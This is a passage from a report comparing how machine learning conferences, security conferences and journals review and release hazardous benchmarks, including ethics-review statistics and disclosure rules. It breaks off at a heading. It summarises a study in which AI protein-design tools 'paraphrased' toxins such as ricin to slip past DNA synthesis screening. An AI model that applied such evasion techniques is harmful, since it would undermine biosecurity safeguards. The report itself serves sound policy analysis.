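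NeurIPS bars reviewers from asking other people to write their reviews, because it cannot check these sub-reviewers for conflicts of interest and they cannot join the discussion. The ban also limits how many people see the files. A reviewer who needs help from, say, a virologist can have that person formally invited through OpenReview. Other venues are looser. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, senior authors could still rely on secondary reviewers and mentor them. ICML encourages first-time reviewers to find a mentor but does not explain whether the mentor may read the submission.

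What authors share may also reach language models. NeurIPS planned a 2026 experiment on its main track, but not its dataset track, in which every reviewer could use a model supplied through OpenReview for some papers and no model for others. TMLR lets reviewers use language models for help with notation or wording, as long as they read the paper and form their own opinion. Its reviewer guidelines do not specify an approved model.

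OpenReview can also leak confidential information. In November 2025 it learned of a software bug that had allowed unauthorised queries and exposed people's identities. ACL Rolling Review replaced chairs whose names had been compromised on nine papers. A team that uploads dangerous questions relies on the same site to keep them private.

Authors may take these risks without getting their data checked, because reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review do not have to read supplementary material. If the virology team uploaded its 300 questions and NeurIPS accepted the paper, the team would not know whether anyone had checked the answer key unless a reviewer mentioned it.

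### What becomes public afterwards?

For hazardous material, the venues differ most in what they publish. If ICML accepts a paper, the original submission, supplementary files and reviews become public. In its FAQ, ICML planned exceptions only for copies of the authors' other papers under review at the same time. So if the virology team put its questions in the supplement, ICML would publish them by default on acceptance. This reverses ICML's position in 2019, when it told authors that it would not make submitted code public.

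ICLR publishes even more. For the 2027 conference, it set a submission deadline of September 16, 2026, and scheduled the public release of reviews for October 29, six weeks before decisions. ICLR eventually releases every submission, including rejected ones, and authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline cannot have it deleted. A team that notices a dangerous detail in its paper after the deadline can revise the paper during the discussion period but cannot count on removing the original.

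Yet ICLR also offers the clearest way to share material privately. Authors can post a link to their code in a comment that only their reviewers and area chairs can see, while code in a ZIP file or at a link in the paper becomes public. ICLR describes this option for code, so the virology team would have to ask whether it could share test questions the same way. Authors can use the option only once the discussion forums open. If that happens when the reviews come out, reviewers will have written their first assessment without seeing the questions.

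TMLR publishes reviews as soon as all of them are in, and later discussion is visible immediately, including any test question a reviewer quotes. ACL Rolling Review does not make its reviews public, and ARR-DC, which collects its review data for research, publishes nothing without the consent of authors and reviewers. If NeurIPS rejects a paper, the authors can choose whether to make its reviews public.

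### One paper, several outcomes

If the virology team decided to show the questions to nobody, it could expect a desk rejection from the Evaluations and Datasets track, but the same paper would be eligible for the NeurIPS main track. The team could submit it there under the "General" contribution type or as "Use-Inspired", which covers new tasks and metrics for a real-world need. Reviewers would then read the paper and decide whether they believed the result without the questions, and they might well reject it. The team would have to choose one track, because NeurIPS treats sending the same paper to both as a dual submission and may reject both copies.

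ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review would probably also consider the paper, though ICML might count the lack of code against it. At TMLR, the outcome would depend on whether the reviewers found the evidence convincing.

The ranking of venues changes if the team is willing to show the questions to reviewers but not to the public. The NeurIPS main track looks suitable, and ICLR may work if the team shares the questions in a private comment. The ICML supplement is unsuitable because the questions would become public if the paper were accepted.

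NeurIPS therefore asks more of a team that offers its questions as a dataset than of one that reports only a score on them. This is reasonable because other researchers need the dataset to build on it. But it gives a team with hazardous questions an incentive to play down the benchmark and present the paper as a finding about a model, even though the finding depends on the quality of the questions. The team could also reach NeurIPS through the journal TMLR, whose reviewers can recommend an accepted paper for a certification that makes it eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, subject to the conditions of the conferences' joint journal-to-conference track.

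## What does ethics review do with dual-use papers?

A reviewer who thinks a virology paper could help someone cause harm may ask for an ethics review, even if the paper follows every rule on sharing data. Ethics reviewers at machine learning conferences advise on how serious the risk is and how the authors could reduce it. They rarely block publication. Much of their work has concerned bias, privacy and consent.

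### How a flagged paper moves through NeurIPS

NeurIPS reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for ethics review. The 2026 review form lists eight kinds of major concern, and a hazardous benchmark would most likely come under "safety and security". NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper not to lower their score as well, because a flag already means the concern would justify rejection if correct.

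In its reviewing guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to flag a paper when it appears to raise an issue under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and they are unsure how serious the issue is or what the authors should do about it. For example, a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails might not seem to have appropriate gated access. A reviewer who doesn't know the field's best practices well enough to help the authors should flag it.

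The virology benchmark could easily lead to a similar flag. Suppose the team had given its questions to anyone who provided a name and an email address. A machine learning researcher reviewing the paper might suspect that this safeguard was too weak, without knowing what a biosecurity specialist would consider adequate, and flag it. But a reviewer who wrongly felt sure that the safeguard was adequate would not flag the paper, and it might never reach a specialist.

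If the problem is clear, reviewers should raise it with the area chair instead of requesting an ethics review. The main track handbook gives the example of a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. Reviewers then judge whether the authors should revise the paper before publication or submit it elsewhere.

NeurIPS (2026) recruited ethics reviewers through an open call in which people nominated themselves to review up to five papers each. It scheduled most ethics reviews for July 6–20, after the main reviewing period, and set aside July 22 to August 13 for late requests. Ethics reviewers effectively join the paper's committee and generally follow the same double-blind rules as the other reviewers.

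NeurIPS does not specify whether ethics reviewers receive the test questions. If the authors had uploaded the questions for the other reviewers, the ethics reviewers would presumably see them too, so flagging a hazardous benchmark would expose its questions to more people. If the authors had withheld the questions from everyone, the ethics reviewers would have to judge the danger from a description.

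According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), an ethics reviewer should decide whether the flagged concern is valid, look for any others, and assess whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The reviewer can suggest further measures, but the authors do not have to eliminate the risk. For the virology benchmark, the reviewer might recommend identity checks or ask the team to remove a sample question from the paper.

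The authors can respond to this advice, and the main reviewers and area chair take it into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is. NeurIPS reports that in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Ordinary reviews of accepted papers always become public, so reviewers who describe a clear concern in them should avoid explaining too precisely why a question is dangerous.

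NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after the conference. If the authors violated the Code of Ethics, NeurIPS may revoke the paper's publication status or inform their institutions.

### Conflicting duties in the Code of Ethics

NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in 2023. Several of its provisions could apply to a hazardous benchmark:

- **Safety.** Researchers should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, including through misuse.
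- **Weapons.** NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal.
- **Security.** Researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities should take concrete steps to protect against them. If a paper exposes a vulnerability in a system, its authors should follow the owner's disclosure procedures.
- **Controlled release.** Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use under safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct.
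- **Reproducibility.** Authors of any submission should supply enough information to reproduce the results.

The weapons ban would not cover the virology paper, because the team's primary goal is to measure what a model can do. The provision on controlled release refers only to models. NeurIPS also asks for stronger protection when authors store or distribute sensitive data, and gives biometric and medical data as examples.

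The main conflict is between the duties of safety and reproducibility. Publishing all 300 questions would improve reproducibility but reduce safety, and withholding them would do the reverse. NeurIPS does not say in the Code which duty takes priority.

The team could argue that the conflict is smaller than it looks. The Code's separate provision on access to artifacts applies "when releasing" them, so it does not oblige anyone to release a dataset. The 2026 handbook's version of the Code also lists "descriptions of the code" among the ways to support reproducibility. The team might therefore describe its methods in detail and offer to run other people's models on the questions. This is only one interpretation, and a reviewer could reply that a description of the questions is not enough to reproduce a score.

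Reviewers could mark a paper down for releasing hazardous data or for withholding it, because the NeurIPS scoring scale lists both incompletely addressed ethical considerations and inadequate reproducibility as reasons to reject. NeurIPS's older *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* don't resolve this conflict. Their examples of possible harm include drug discovery methods that could also design biochemical weapons, and they allow reviewers to consider whether authors can restrict distribution. But they also say that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery.

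### Different approaches at other conferences

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS Code but sorts concerns into six categories. In ICML's *Research Ethics*, the category that best fits the virology benchmark is "inappropriate potential applications and impact", whose example mentions weapons. ICML also has a privacy and security category, but its example is about protecting people's identities. ICML expects authors to discuss risks directly associated with their work, but doesn't require them to fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. A benchmark whose answer key contains dangerous information could hardly rely on that exemption.

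Area chairs have more control over flags at ICML. ICML (2026) instructs them to dismiss a flag, handle it with the reviewers and authors, or send the paper to ethics review. They may dismiss concerns that have only a tenuous connection to the paper. A paper sent to ethics review should get two reviews, and if the ethics reviewers think the problem can't be fixed, an ethics chair acts as a third reviewer. The program chairs make the final decision.

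ICLR recommends an ethics statement for papers that raise questions under its code of ethics. The statement may be up to a page long and doesn't count toward the page limit. ICLR's suggested topics include dataset releases and "potentially harmful insights", which comes close to describing an information hazard. The virology team could use the statement to explain why it withheld the questions, without disclosing anything hazardous.

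In its code, last reviewed in August 2020, ICLR asks researchers to minimise threats to health and safety and to present methods and results reproducibly. It does not rank these duties either, and describes the code as a set of principles that "should not be seen as prescriptive". One principle is to disclose a system's capabilities fully to "the appropriate parties". The team could read this as support for showing its evidence to selected experts, though ICLR does not mention that arrangement.

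ACL Rolling Review has tried to reduce unnecessary flags. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) explain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a dataset on a sensitive topic does not need a full ethics review merely because someone might misuse it. A lack of transparency about artifacts does not need one either, and reviewers can raise it in their ordinary reviews. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", meaning an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. That standard may be hard to apply to virology questions, because language researchers have few norms for handling them.

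### From impact statements to a checklist

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) traces these policies partly to a 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss both the good and the bad consequences of their research.

NeurIPS first required a "broader impact" statement in 2020. It also warned in its call for papers, quoted in the online post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality. Thirteen papers received ethics reviews that year. NeurIPS rejected four for ethical reasons and conditionally accepted seven.

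In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with its checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) presented as a way to consolidate the previous year's effort. Authors no longer needed a separate section on impact, but NeurIPS still encouraged them to discuss possible negative effects.

Many authors then left out societal impact. Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They read a random sample of 231 statements. In 33 of these, authors mentioned malicious users and named dangers ranging from fake news to biochemical weapons. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only 5 described one the authors had already used. A team that restricts access to its hazardous questions is therefore doing more than most of these authors reported doing.

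The same researchers also read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers were private, so the public sample may give a poor picture of the most serious cases.

### How many papers do reviewers flag?

Conference organisers have published figures on ethics review for several years. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gave the most detailed account. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and NeurIPS (2023) covered the next two years. ICLR (2023) and NAACL (2021), a language technology conference, also reported how many papers their reviewers flagged.

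| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 (8%) | Not included here |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected on ethical grounds; 8 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 31 dataset papers with confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported |
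| ICLR 2023 | Not reported | 190 | 5 accepted on conditions |

Luccioni and colleagues counted 500 flagged papers for 2022, while the preliminary figures that NeurIPS published a year later add up to 474. The 2023 figures appear to be the latest NeurIPS has released, so it is unclear how often reviewers flag papers now.

Reviewers flag dataset papers for ethics review much more often than other papers. In 2023, they flagged 11% of submissions to the Datasets and Benchmarks track and 3.2% of submissions to the main track. None of the reports gives a separate count of dual-use papers. In the main track that year, reviewers flagged 122 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for inappropriate applications and impact. The last two groups could include hazardous benchmarks, but they could also include papers on other topics, such as facial recognition.

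Whether a paper is flagged also depends heavily on who reviews it. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Some of the disagreement came from mistaken flags, such as for plagiarism or poorly presented results. Reviewers also missed papers that should have had an ethics review. The organisers later found some of these by searching for terms related to withdrawn datasets, surveillance and biometric data. They could search for pathogens or hacking techniques in the same way, but they would also find many harmless papers.

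### Does ethics review come too late?

Ethics reviewers see a paper only after the authors have finished the research. In 2026, they were due to start two months after the deadline for dataset papers. By then a paper may already be public, because NeurIPS and ICLR both allow preprints. If a preprint contained a dangerous question, the conference could reject the paper or remove the question from its own version, but neither would remove the copies already online.

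Bengio and colleagues wrote that the process was meant to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. They assigned ethics reviewers even to papers likely to fail on technical grounds, so that the authors could use the advice in future work. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%), and some said they had benefited.

Conference ethics review may also encourage institutions to review projects earlier. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started similar efforts and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. An early review could change a benchmark before anyone writes the questions. But this does not help teams whose institutions have no such process, and advice for future projects cannot undo the publication of a hazardous protocol.

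The objection is weaker when the authors have withheld the most dangerous material. If the virology team posted a preprint containing its scores and general methods but none of its questions, ethics reviewers could still recommend stricter access controls or a smaller public release. In 2021, ethics reviewers recommended restricting the distribution of data or code for some papers. They would be too late if the hazard lay in an elicitation method that the preprint already described.

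NeurIPS has fixed one problem with the timing of ethics reviews. Liu and colleagues noted that in 2021, these reviews arrived after authors had seen their ordinary reviews and scores. In 2026, the main ethics review period ended two days before authors saw any reviews. Conferences still have to ensure that authors follow the ethics reviewers' advice. In 2021, NeurIPS checked this before final acceptance only for papers it had accepted conditionally. ICML now makes area chairs responsible for working with authors to carry out reasonable recommendations.

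### Can volunteers judge biological and cyber hazards?

Ethics reviewers have often been experts in subjects other than dual-use hazards. Of the 105 people NeurIPS recruited in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, 47 in harmful applications and impact, and 34 in privacy and security. NeurIPS did not record how many understood pathogens or cyberattacks. The following year, participants complained that the expertise categories made it hard to match reviewers to a paper's specific problems.

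The categories are still broad. Reviewers who flag a paper at ICML choose the expertise that an ethics reviewer should have. The options do not include biology or cybersecurity, but reviewers can choose "Other" and explain what they need (ICML, 2026). At NeurIPS, "safety and security" could cover both a virology benchmark and an unsafe self-driving car.

For NeurIPS, finding ethics reviewers with the right knowledge is probably harder than finding enough volunteers. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.2% of main-track papers for ethics review, and 396 people volunteered as ethics reviewers. At the same rate, about 690 of the 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025 would have needed ethics reviews. That would have required at least 276 volunteers, assuming two reviews per paper and five papers per volunteer.

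In the organisers' defence, Bengio and colleagues said they had recruited qualified people from many disciplines, including some outside machine learning, and had used an algorithm to match them to papers. Reviewers can also ask many useful questions without knowing virology. A privacy expert could notice that the virology team had no procedure for approving users, that its shared password never expired, or that it had promised gated access without saying who would maintain it.

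The same expert probably could not tell whether an answer in the key gave a criminal new help or repeated a textbook. A mistake could mean restricting a harmless benchmark or approving the release of a dangerous one. Ethics reviewers often disagree even on more familiar subjects. For about a quarter of the papers that had two ethics reviews in 2021, the reviewers disagreed on whether there was any ethical issue.

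NeurIPS can invite an outside expert to help with an individual paper, and ACL Rolling Review's ethics chairs screen flagged papers before assigning reviewers. But someone must first realise that the paper needs a specialist, and there is little time to find one. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* advise conferences to allow at least two to three weeks for ethics review, and the main ethics review period at NeurIPS in 2026 lasted about two weeks. A biosecurity expert who joined halfway through would have about a week to assess 300 questions, if the team agreed to share them.

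## How do security conferences treat artifacts that cannot be shared?

Leading security conferences publish research on computer security, so the virology team could not send its paper to one. Their policies are still a useful comparison for NeurIPS, whose rules on private data do not mention hazardous content. Security researchers routinely work with material that criminals could use, and some of their conferences have written exceptions for it.

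The four leading security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). All four publish some research on AI. USENIX, for example, has accepted a paper on using language models to automate penetration testing, which means testing a system's defences by trying to break in.

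Suppose a second team has tested whether an AI model can find security flaws in 40 programs, each with one flaw. In 30 of the programs, the flaw is public and the software's maker has fixed it. The team discovered the other 10 flaws while preparing the test, and nobody has fixed them yet. The model found 21 of the 30 known flaws and 3 of the 10 new ones, or 24 of the 40 (60%).

### The USENIX Security policy for 2026

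USENIX requires every paper to include an "Open Science" appendix of up to one page and desk-rejects papers without one. Authors must list every artifact that reviewers need to evaluate the paper's contribution and explain how reviewers can get it. The artifacts must be available at submission. Reviewers use them in their assessment, so the files and links must not reveal who the authors are.

Authors who cannot share an artifact must explain why in the same appendix. USENIX's examples of reasons are that a licence forbids sharing, that sharing could harm people involved in the study, or that somebody could use an attack method before defences are in place. The last reason fits the second team's 10 unfixed flaws. USENIX's call for artifacts adds nondisclosure agreements and ethical concerns, and mentions zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed).

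If the reviewers do not accept the explanation, the authors must submit the artifact or USENIX will reject the paper. Authors who withhold one artifact must still share the rest. The second team would have to supply the 30 programs with known flaws, and probably the code that ran and scored the model. Reviewers could then check the 21 successes on known flaws, but not the 3 successes on new ones, which are better evidence that the model can find a flaw it has never read about.

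USENIX asks authors to explain why an artifact is unavailable during review or after publication, which suggests that authors may show reviewers an artifact without making it public. However, it also accepts papers only on the condition that any artifact provided at submission remains publicly available. Taken literally, this would require a team to publish its unfixed flaws only if it had shown them to reviewers. USENIX probably does not intend this, because it has a separate arrangement for sensitive artifacts. A cautious team would still ask the chairs before uploading anything, as USENIX advises when authors are in doubt.

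USENIX lets authors store sensitive files permanently in a repository such as Zenodo, using its restricted-access feature to limit who can open them. Unlike NeurIPS, which requires gated datasets to be open to a large section of the public, USENIX does not require broad access to these files. But authors must deposit everything else publicly, and USENIX will withdraw its acceptance if they restrict harmless material.

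After USENIX Security conditionally accepts a paper, its Artifact Evaluation Committee checks the artifacts. In the first 2026 submission cycle, authors received decisions on December 4, 2025, and most had one week to submit their artifacts. At least two committee members examine each submission. They check that everything the authors promised is public and permanently available, matches what reviewers saw, and covers the paper's main contributions. A personal website or GitHub page does not count as permanent. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, the conference withdraws its acceptance if an artifact fails this check or arrives late.

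This compulsory check covers only availability. Authors can also ask the committee to test whether an artifact works and whether it reproduces the paper's main results. USENIX allows this even when authors cannot make the artifact public. Committee members must keep it confidential and may not retain any part of it. If a machine learning conference offered the same service, two people could run the AI model on the virology team's 300 questions and see whether it scored about 165. They probably would not notice an error in the answer key unless they knew virology. USENIX runs this test after acceptance, so it cannot influence the decision.

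USENIX describes the exceptions inconsistently. USENIX Security's shorter statement, *Ethics and open science policy*, says that failure to share artifacts publicly and permanently will lead to immediate rejection, and mentions no acceptable reason for withholding them. An author who read only that page might give up on a paper that the full policy allows.

### What USENIX changed between 2025 and 2027

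USENIX introduced its open science policy in 2025, telling authors to make their research results public or explain why they could not. But USENIX did not expect the artifacts until the camera-ready deadline, so reviewers could recommend a paper without seeing any of them. In 2026, it moved the artifact deadline to the day of submission.

In 2026, USENIX also stopped inviting authors to make major revisions. Reviewers can still ask for small changes, which authors make within about two weeks. If a team's reason for withholding an artifact doesn't convince the reviewers, the team has little time to prepare a safer version.

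In 2025, USENIX refused to consider papers that came with nondisclosure agreements. Its 2026 confidentiality rules do not repeat that restriction, but they do not offer such agreements either. Reviewers must treat every submission as confidential and read it only to evaluate it. Authors who want a stronger promise from individual reviewers have no obvious way to get one.

USENIX's preliminary call for papers for 2027 still requires the Open Science appendix but only recommends an ethics appendix, which was required in 2025 and 2026.

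It is not clear that such policies make authors share more. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, used software to find links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers that the four conferences had published since 2000. Sharing rose steadily. Recent policy changes did not consistently coincide with further increases, but they did coincide with a clear move to more stable hosting services. A count of links cannot show how many authors had a good reason to share nothing, or how often reviewers accepted such a reason.

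### ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS

ACM CCS adopted an open science policy for its 2026 conference. In its paper template, the conference asks for an appendix much like USENIX's and gives example reasons for withholding artifacts, including responsible disclosure and the danger of releasing an attack method too early. It also encourages authors who cannot share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts so that reviewers can at least assess the method.

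Under a rule like this, the virology team could show reviewers some real questions with the dangerous details removed, or harmless questions it had written in the same way. Reviewers could judge whether the questions were clear and whether the scoring made sense, but they could not tell from the harmless questions whether the hidden questions had correct answers.

ACM CCS lets authors put a login for their artifacts in the appendix. This is convenient for anonymous reviewers, but it makes the security of the artifacts depend on the security of the submission site. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that a breach of HotCRP, the site that handles its submissions, had let outsiders download about 500 PDFs and attachments before the submission deadline. Keeping hazardous files in a separate repository would not protect them if the password was in a stolen PDF. USENIX Security also uses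 HotCRP.

At IEEE S&P, artifact evaluation in 2026 was optional and began after authors had received their decisions. The conference expected every artifact in the process to become public. It could accommodate a delayed release, for example of an exploit under embargo, but would not evaluate proprietary artifacts that their owners would never release. The second team could have had its 10 new flaws evaluated, then published them after the makers had fixed them. A team that planned to keep its material secret forever would probably not have qualified for evaluation, but IEEE S&P could still have accepted its paper.

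NDSS also lets authors choose what to have evaluated, according to the *Call for Artifacts* on secartifacts, a website that publishes artifact rules for security conferences. Papers that still need revision are eligible alongside accepted ones, but their authors must explain how the planned changes relate to the artifact.

### The stakeholder-based ethics analysis

In 2026, USENIX required authors to include an ethics appendix that either presented a stakeholder-based analysis or justified another approach. A stakeholder is any person, group or institution that might affect the research or be affected by it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct stakeholders, such as study participants and the people who maintain the software, from indirect ones, such as the software's users. It usually counts attackers as indirect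 stakeholders because they might misuse the published results.

Authors first identify the stakeholders, including themselves, and then describe how the research and its publication could affect each one. USENIX suggests using the principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 ethical framework for computing research: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Authors also explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain. Finally, they justify their decision to do the research and, separately, their decision to publish it.

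USENIX tells authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is complete. Separating these decisions is useful for a dangerous capability evaluation. The virology team could have had good reasons to test the model, such as warning its developer, and still have good reasons not to publish the questions.

USENIX does not consider approval from an institutional review board, which oversees research on human participants, to be enough, because it does not expect these boards to understand security research well. Authors also cannot justify their work just by citing an earlier paper that used the same procedure. An AI evaluation team could easily make that argument, but a benchmark that was harmless to publish when models scored 5% may be more dangerous to publish once they score 55%.

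In 2026, ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* required an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and told authors to include one if they were unsure. It referred them to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance.

### Inconsistent rules and mere compliance

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, ACM CCS 2026) reports how the four conferences handle ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers dating back to 1998, 37 review forms from 2019 onwards, and interviews with 20 researchers, 10 senior and 10 junior. Most of the senior interviewees had chaired a conference's program committee or its ethics committee.

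The researchers found that the conferences developed their rules separately. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and the other two in 2017. By early 2026, three of the conferences had research ethics committees to examine papers that reviewers flag, while ACM CCS left this to the chairs of its subject tracks. As at NeurIPS, these committees can only make recommendations.

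Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. This inconsistency gives authors with a hazardous artifact an incentive to try each conference until one accepts their reasons for withholding it.

More than half of the interviewees said that compulsory ethics sections helped them think about their research, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could encourage such minimal effort. Hantke and colleagues compared the problem to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords.

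The study was about ethics rules, but authors could treat the Open Science appendix the same way, by copying a sentence like "We withhold the data to prevent misuse" from one paper to the next. Reviewers would learn more if authors had to say who could misuse which part of the data and what would have to change before they could release it.

The interviewees strongly supported adding outside experts to the ethics committees (4.6 out of 5 on average). They mostly suggested philosophers, sociologists and lawyers, who could improve the reasoning in an ethics review but probably could not judge how dangerous a particular artifact was. The study had only 20 interviews, too few to show how common these opinions are, and researchers who care about ethics may have been more willing to take part.

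Hantke and colleagues also write that compulsory ethics sections led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle of USENIX Security 2025, mainly because papers lacked the section. They cite a message from the conference's chairs, which *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes in part. The chairs rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The quoted passage does not give the number of submissions per cycle, but 245 rejections would exceed 20% if the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, or roughly half the year's total, which is plausible.

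The cause is harder to confirm because the submission policies also covered anonymity, formatting and length, and the quoted passage does not give the number of papers that broke each rule. Hantke and colleagues' explanation has some indirect support. After the first cycle, USENIX revised its instructions to specify that ethics and open science each needed their own section, and the number of these rejections then fell by more than half. The chairs rejected these papers for breaking submission rules, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the papers described unethical research.

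### How disclosure limits secrecy

Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report it privately to the people who can fix it, typically the software's maker, and publish the details after a patch is available or an agreed period has passed.

USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it unless they have strong reasons to wait, because attackers may find the same flaw independently and users remain in danger while researchers keep quiet. It may reject a paper if the researchers did not report the flaw before submission and cannot justify the delay. If a flaw affects many organisations, researchers can report it through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They must name the organisations they told and describe what happened.

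The conference schedule also allows time for repairs before a paper becomes public. Submissions for the first 2026 cycle were due by August 26, 2025. USENIX planned to publish accepted papers after the final versions were due in January, but authors could request an embargo until the conference opened on August 12, 2026, almost a year after submission.

Suppose the makers of the affected software fixed 8 of the second team's 10 new flaws during that year. The team could then publish those 8 test items with much less risk, and other researchers could check 38 of the 40 items. Contamination might make the published items less useful for testing later models, but the original result would be easier to verify.

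Some material stays dangerous for longer. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that hardware makers have long development cycles and that some companies had broken embargoes. Users may also be slow to install a patch. Davis and colleagues describe another difficulty in their ethics analysis of a tool that finds flaws in the networking software of small devices. Attackers could exploit the flaws that the paper reports, but they could also run the tool on other software, which patching the reported flaws would not prevent. Likewise, if the second team's elicitation prompts and tools make an AI model much better at finding flaws, they will still work after every flaw in the test has a patch.

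### Why a virology question has no patch

The virology team cannot report its 300 questions to anyone who could make them safe to publish. An answer that helps someone work with a dangerous pathogen will still be correct next year. Vaccines and treatments can reduce the harm from some pathogens, but they may take years to develop and do not reach everyone.

The AI model's developer is the closest equivalent to a software maker. The team could report its results privately to the developer, which could train the model to refuse such questions or add a filter that blocks the answers. This would make the model safer but not the answer key, because a person could use the key without any model. It also would not change copies of an openly released model that people had already downloaded.

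The security conferences' most relevant exception therefore fits biology poorly. Authors who withhold an attack method until defences are in place can usually name the event that will end the secrecy. The virology team could not, so it would have to cite a broader reason, such as ethical concerns, and ask reviewers to approve an exception with no end date. A restricted deposit like the one USENIX recommends would suit the team's questions better than a delayed release, but someone would have to review access requests for decades, perhaps long after the authors had moved to other work.

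The team could at least set a date for reconsidering its decision. Some questions might become less sensitive if the same information appeared in standard textbooks, or if a good treatment became available. The team could then release those and withhold the rest.

Publication also probably helps defenders less in biology than in security. Publishing the details of a software flaw can push a slow company to fix it and help other people protect their systems. A private report to the developer and public health authorities would probably provide most of the protection that the virology team's work can offer. The main reason to publish the questions would be to let other scientists check the result.

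## How do journals publish studies with restricted data or code?

The virology team could also send its paper to a scientific journal, where an editor has more time to negotiate over hazardous material. The clearest recent example is a study of DNA screening by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, which *Science* published in October 2025. Readers must apply to a non-profit organisation to see the most sensitive data and code. The study resembles a dangerous capability evaluation because the researchers tested whether AI tools could help someone get around a safeguard against biological weapons.

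### What the study tested

Companies that make DNA to order use software to detect orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. The software mostly looks for similarity to known threats. In 2023, Horvitz and Wittmann, both at Microsoft, tried to get past it with AI protein-design tools.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A design tool can propose a very different order that should still fold into almost the same shape, so the new protein might be as toxic as the original, but the software might not recognize it. The researchers called this paraphrasing.

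The researchers started with ricin, a well-known toxin. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, recalled in *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that he tested the software on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin and it caught almost none. The researchers then widened the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They generated more than 75,000 variants with open-source AI tools and ran them through four screening tools.

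Nobody made the variants in a laboratory, so the researchers had to estimate which ones would still work. Wittmann explained on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team predicted each variant's structure by computer, then scored how plausible the prediction was and how closely it matched the original protein. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to keep their function, so they were the most important to catch.

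At first, some tools flagged hardly any of these high-scoring variants. After the companies updated their software, about 3% still went undetected. Many of those might be harmless, because a predicted structure does not prove that a protein works. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

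As security researchers do, the team kept the flaw secret until the companies had repaired it. Around July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, about the flaw. It posted a preprint that December, ten months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Wittmann said that the first repairs took a week or two and the first draft took a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it could publish.

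### What did the reviewers ask for?

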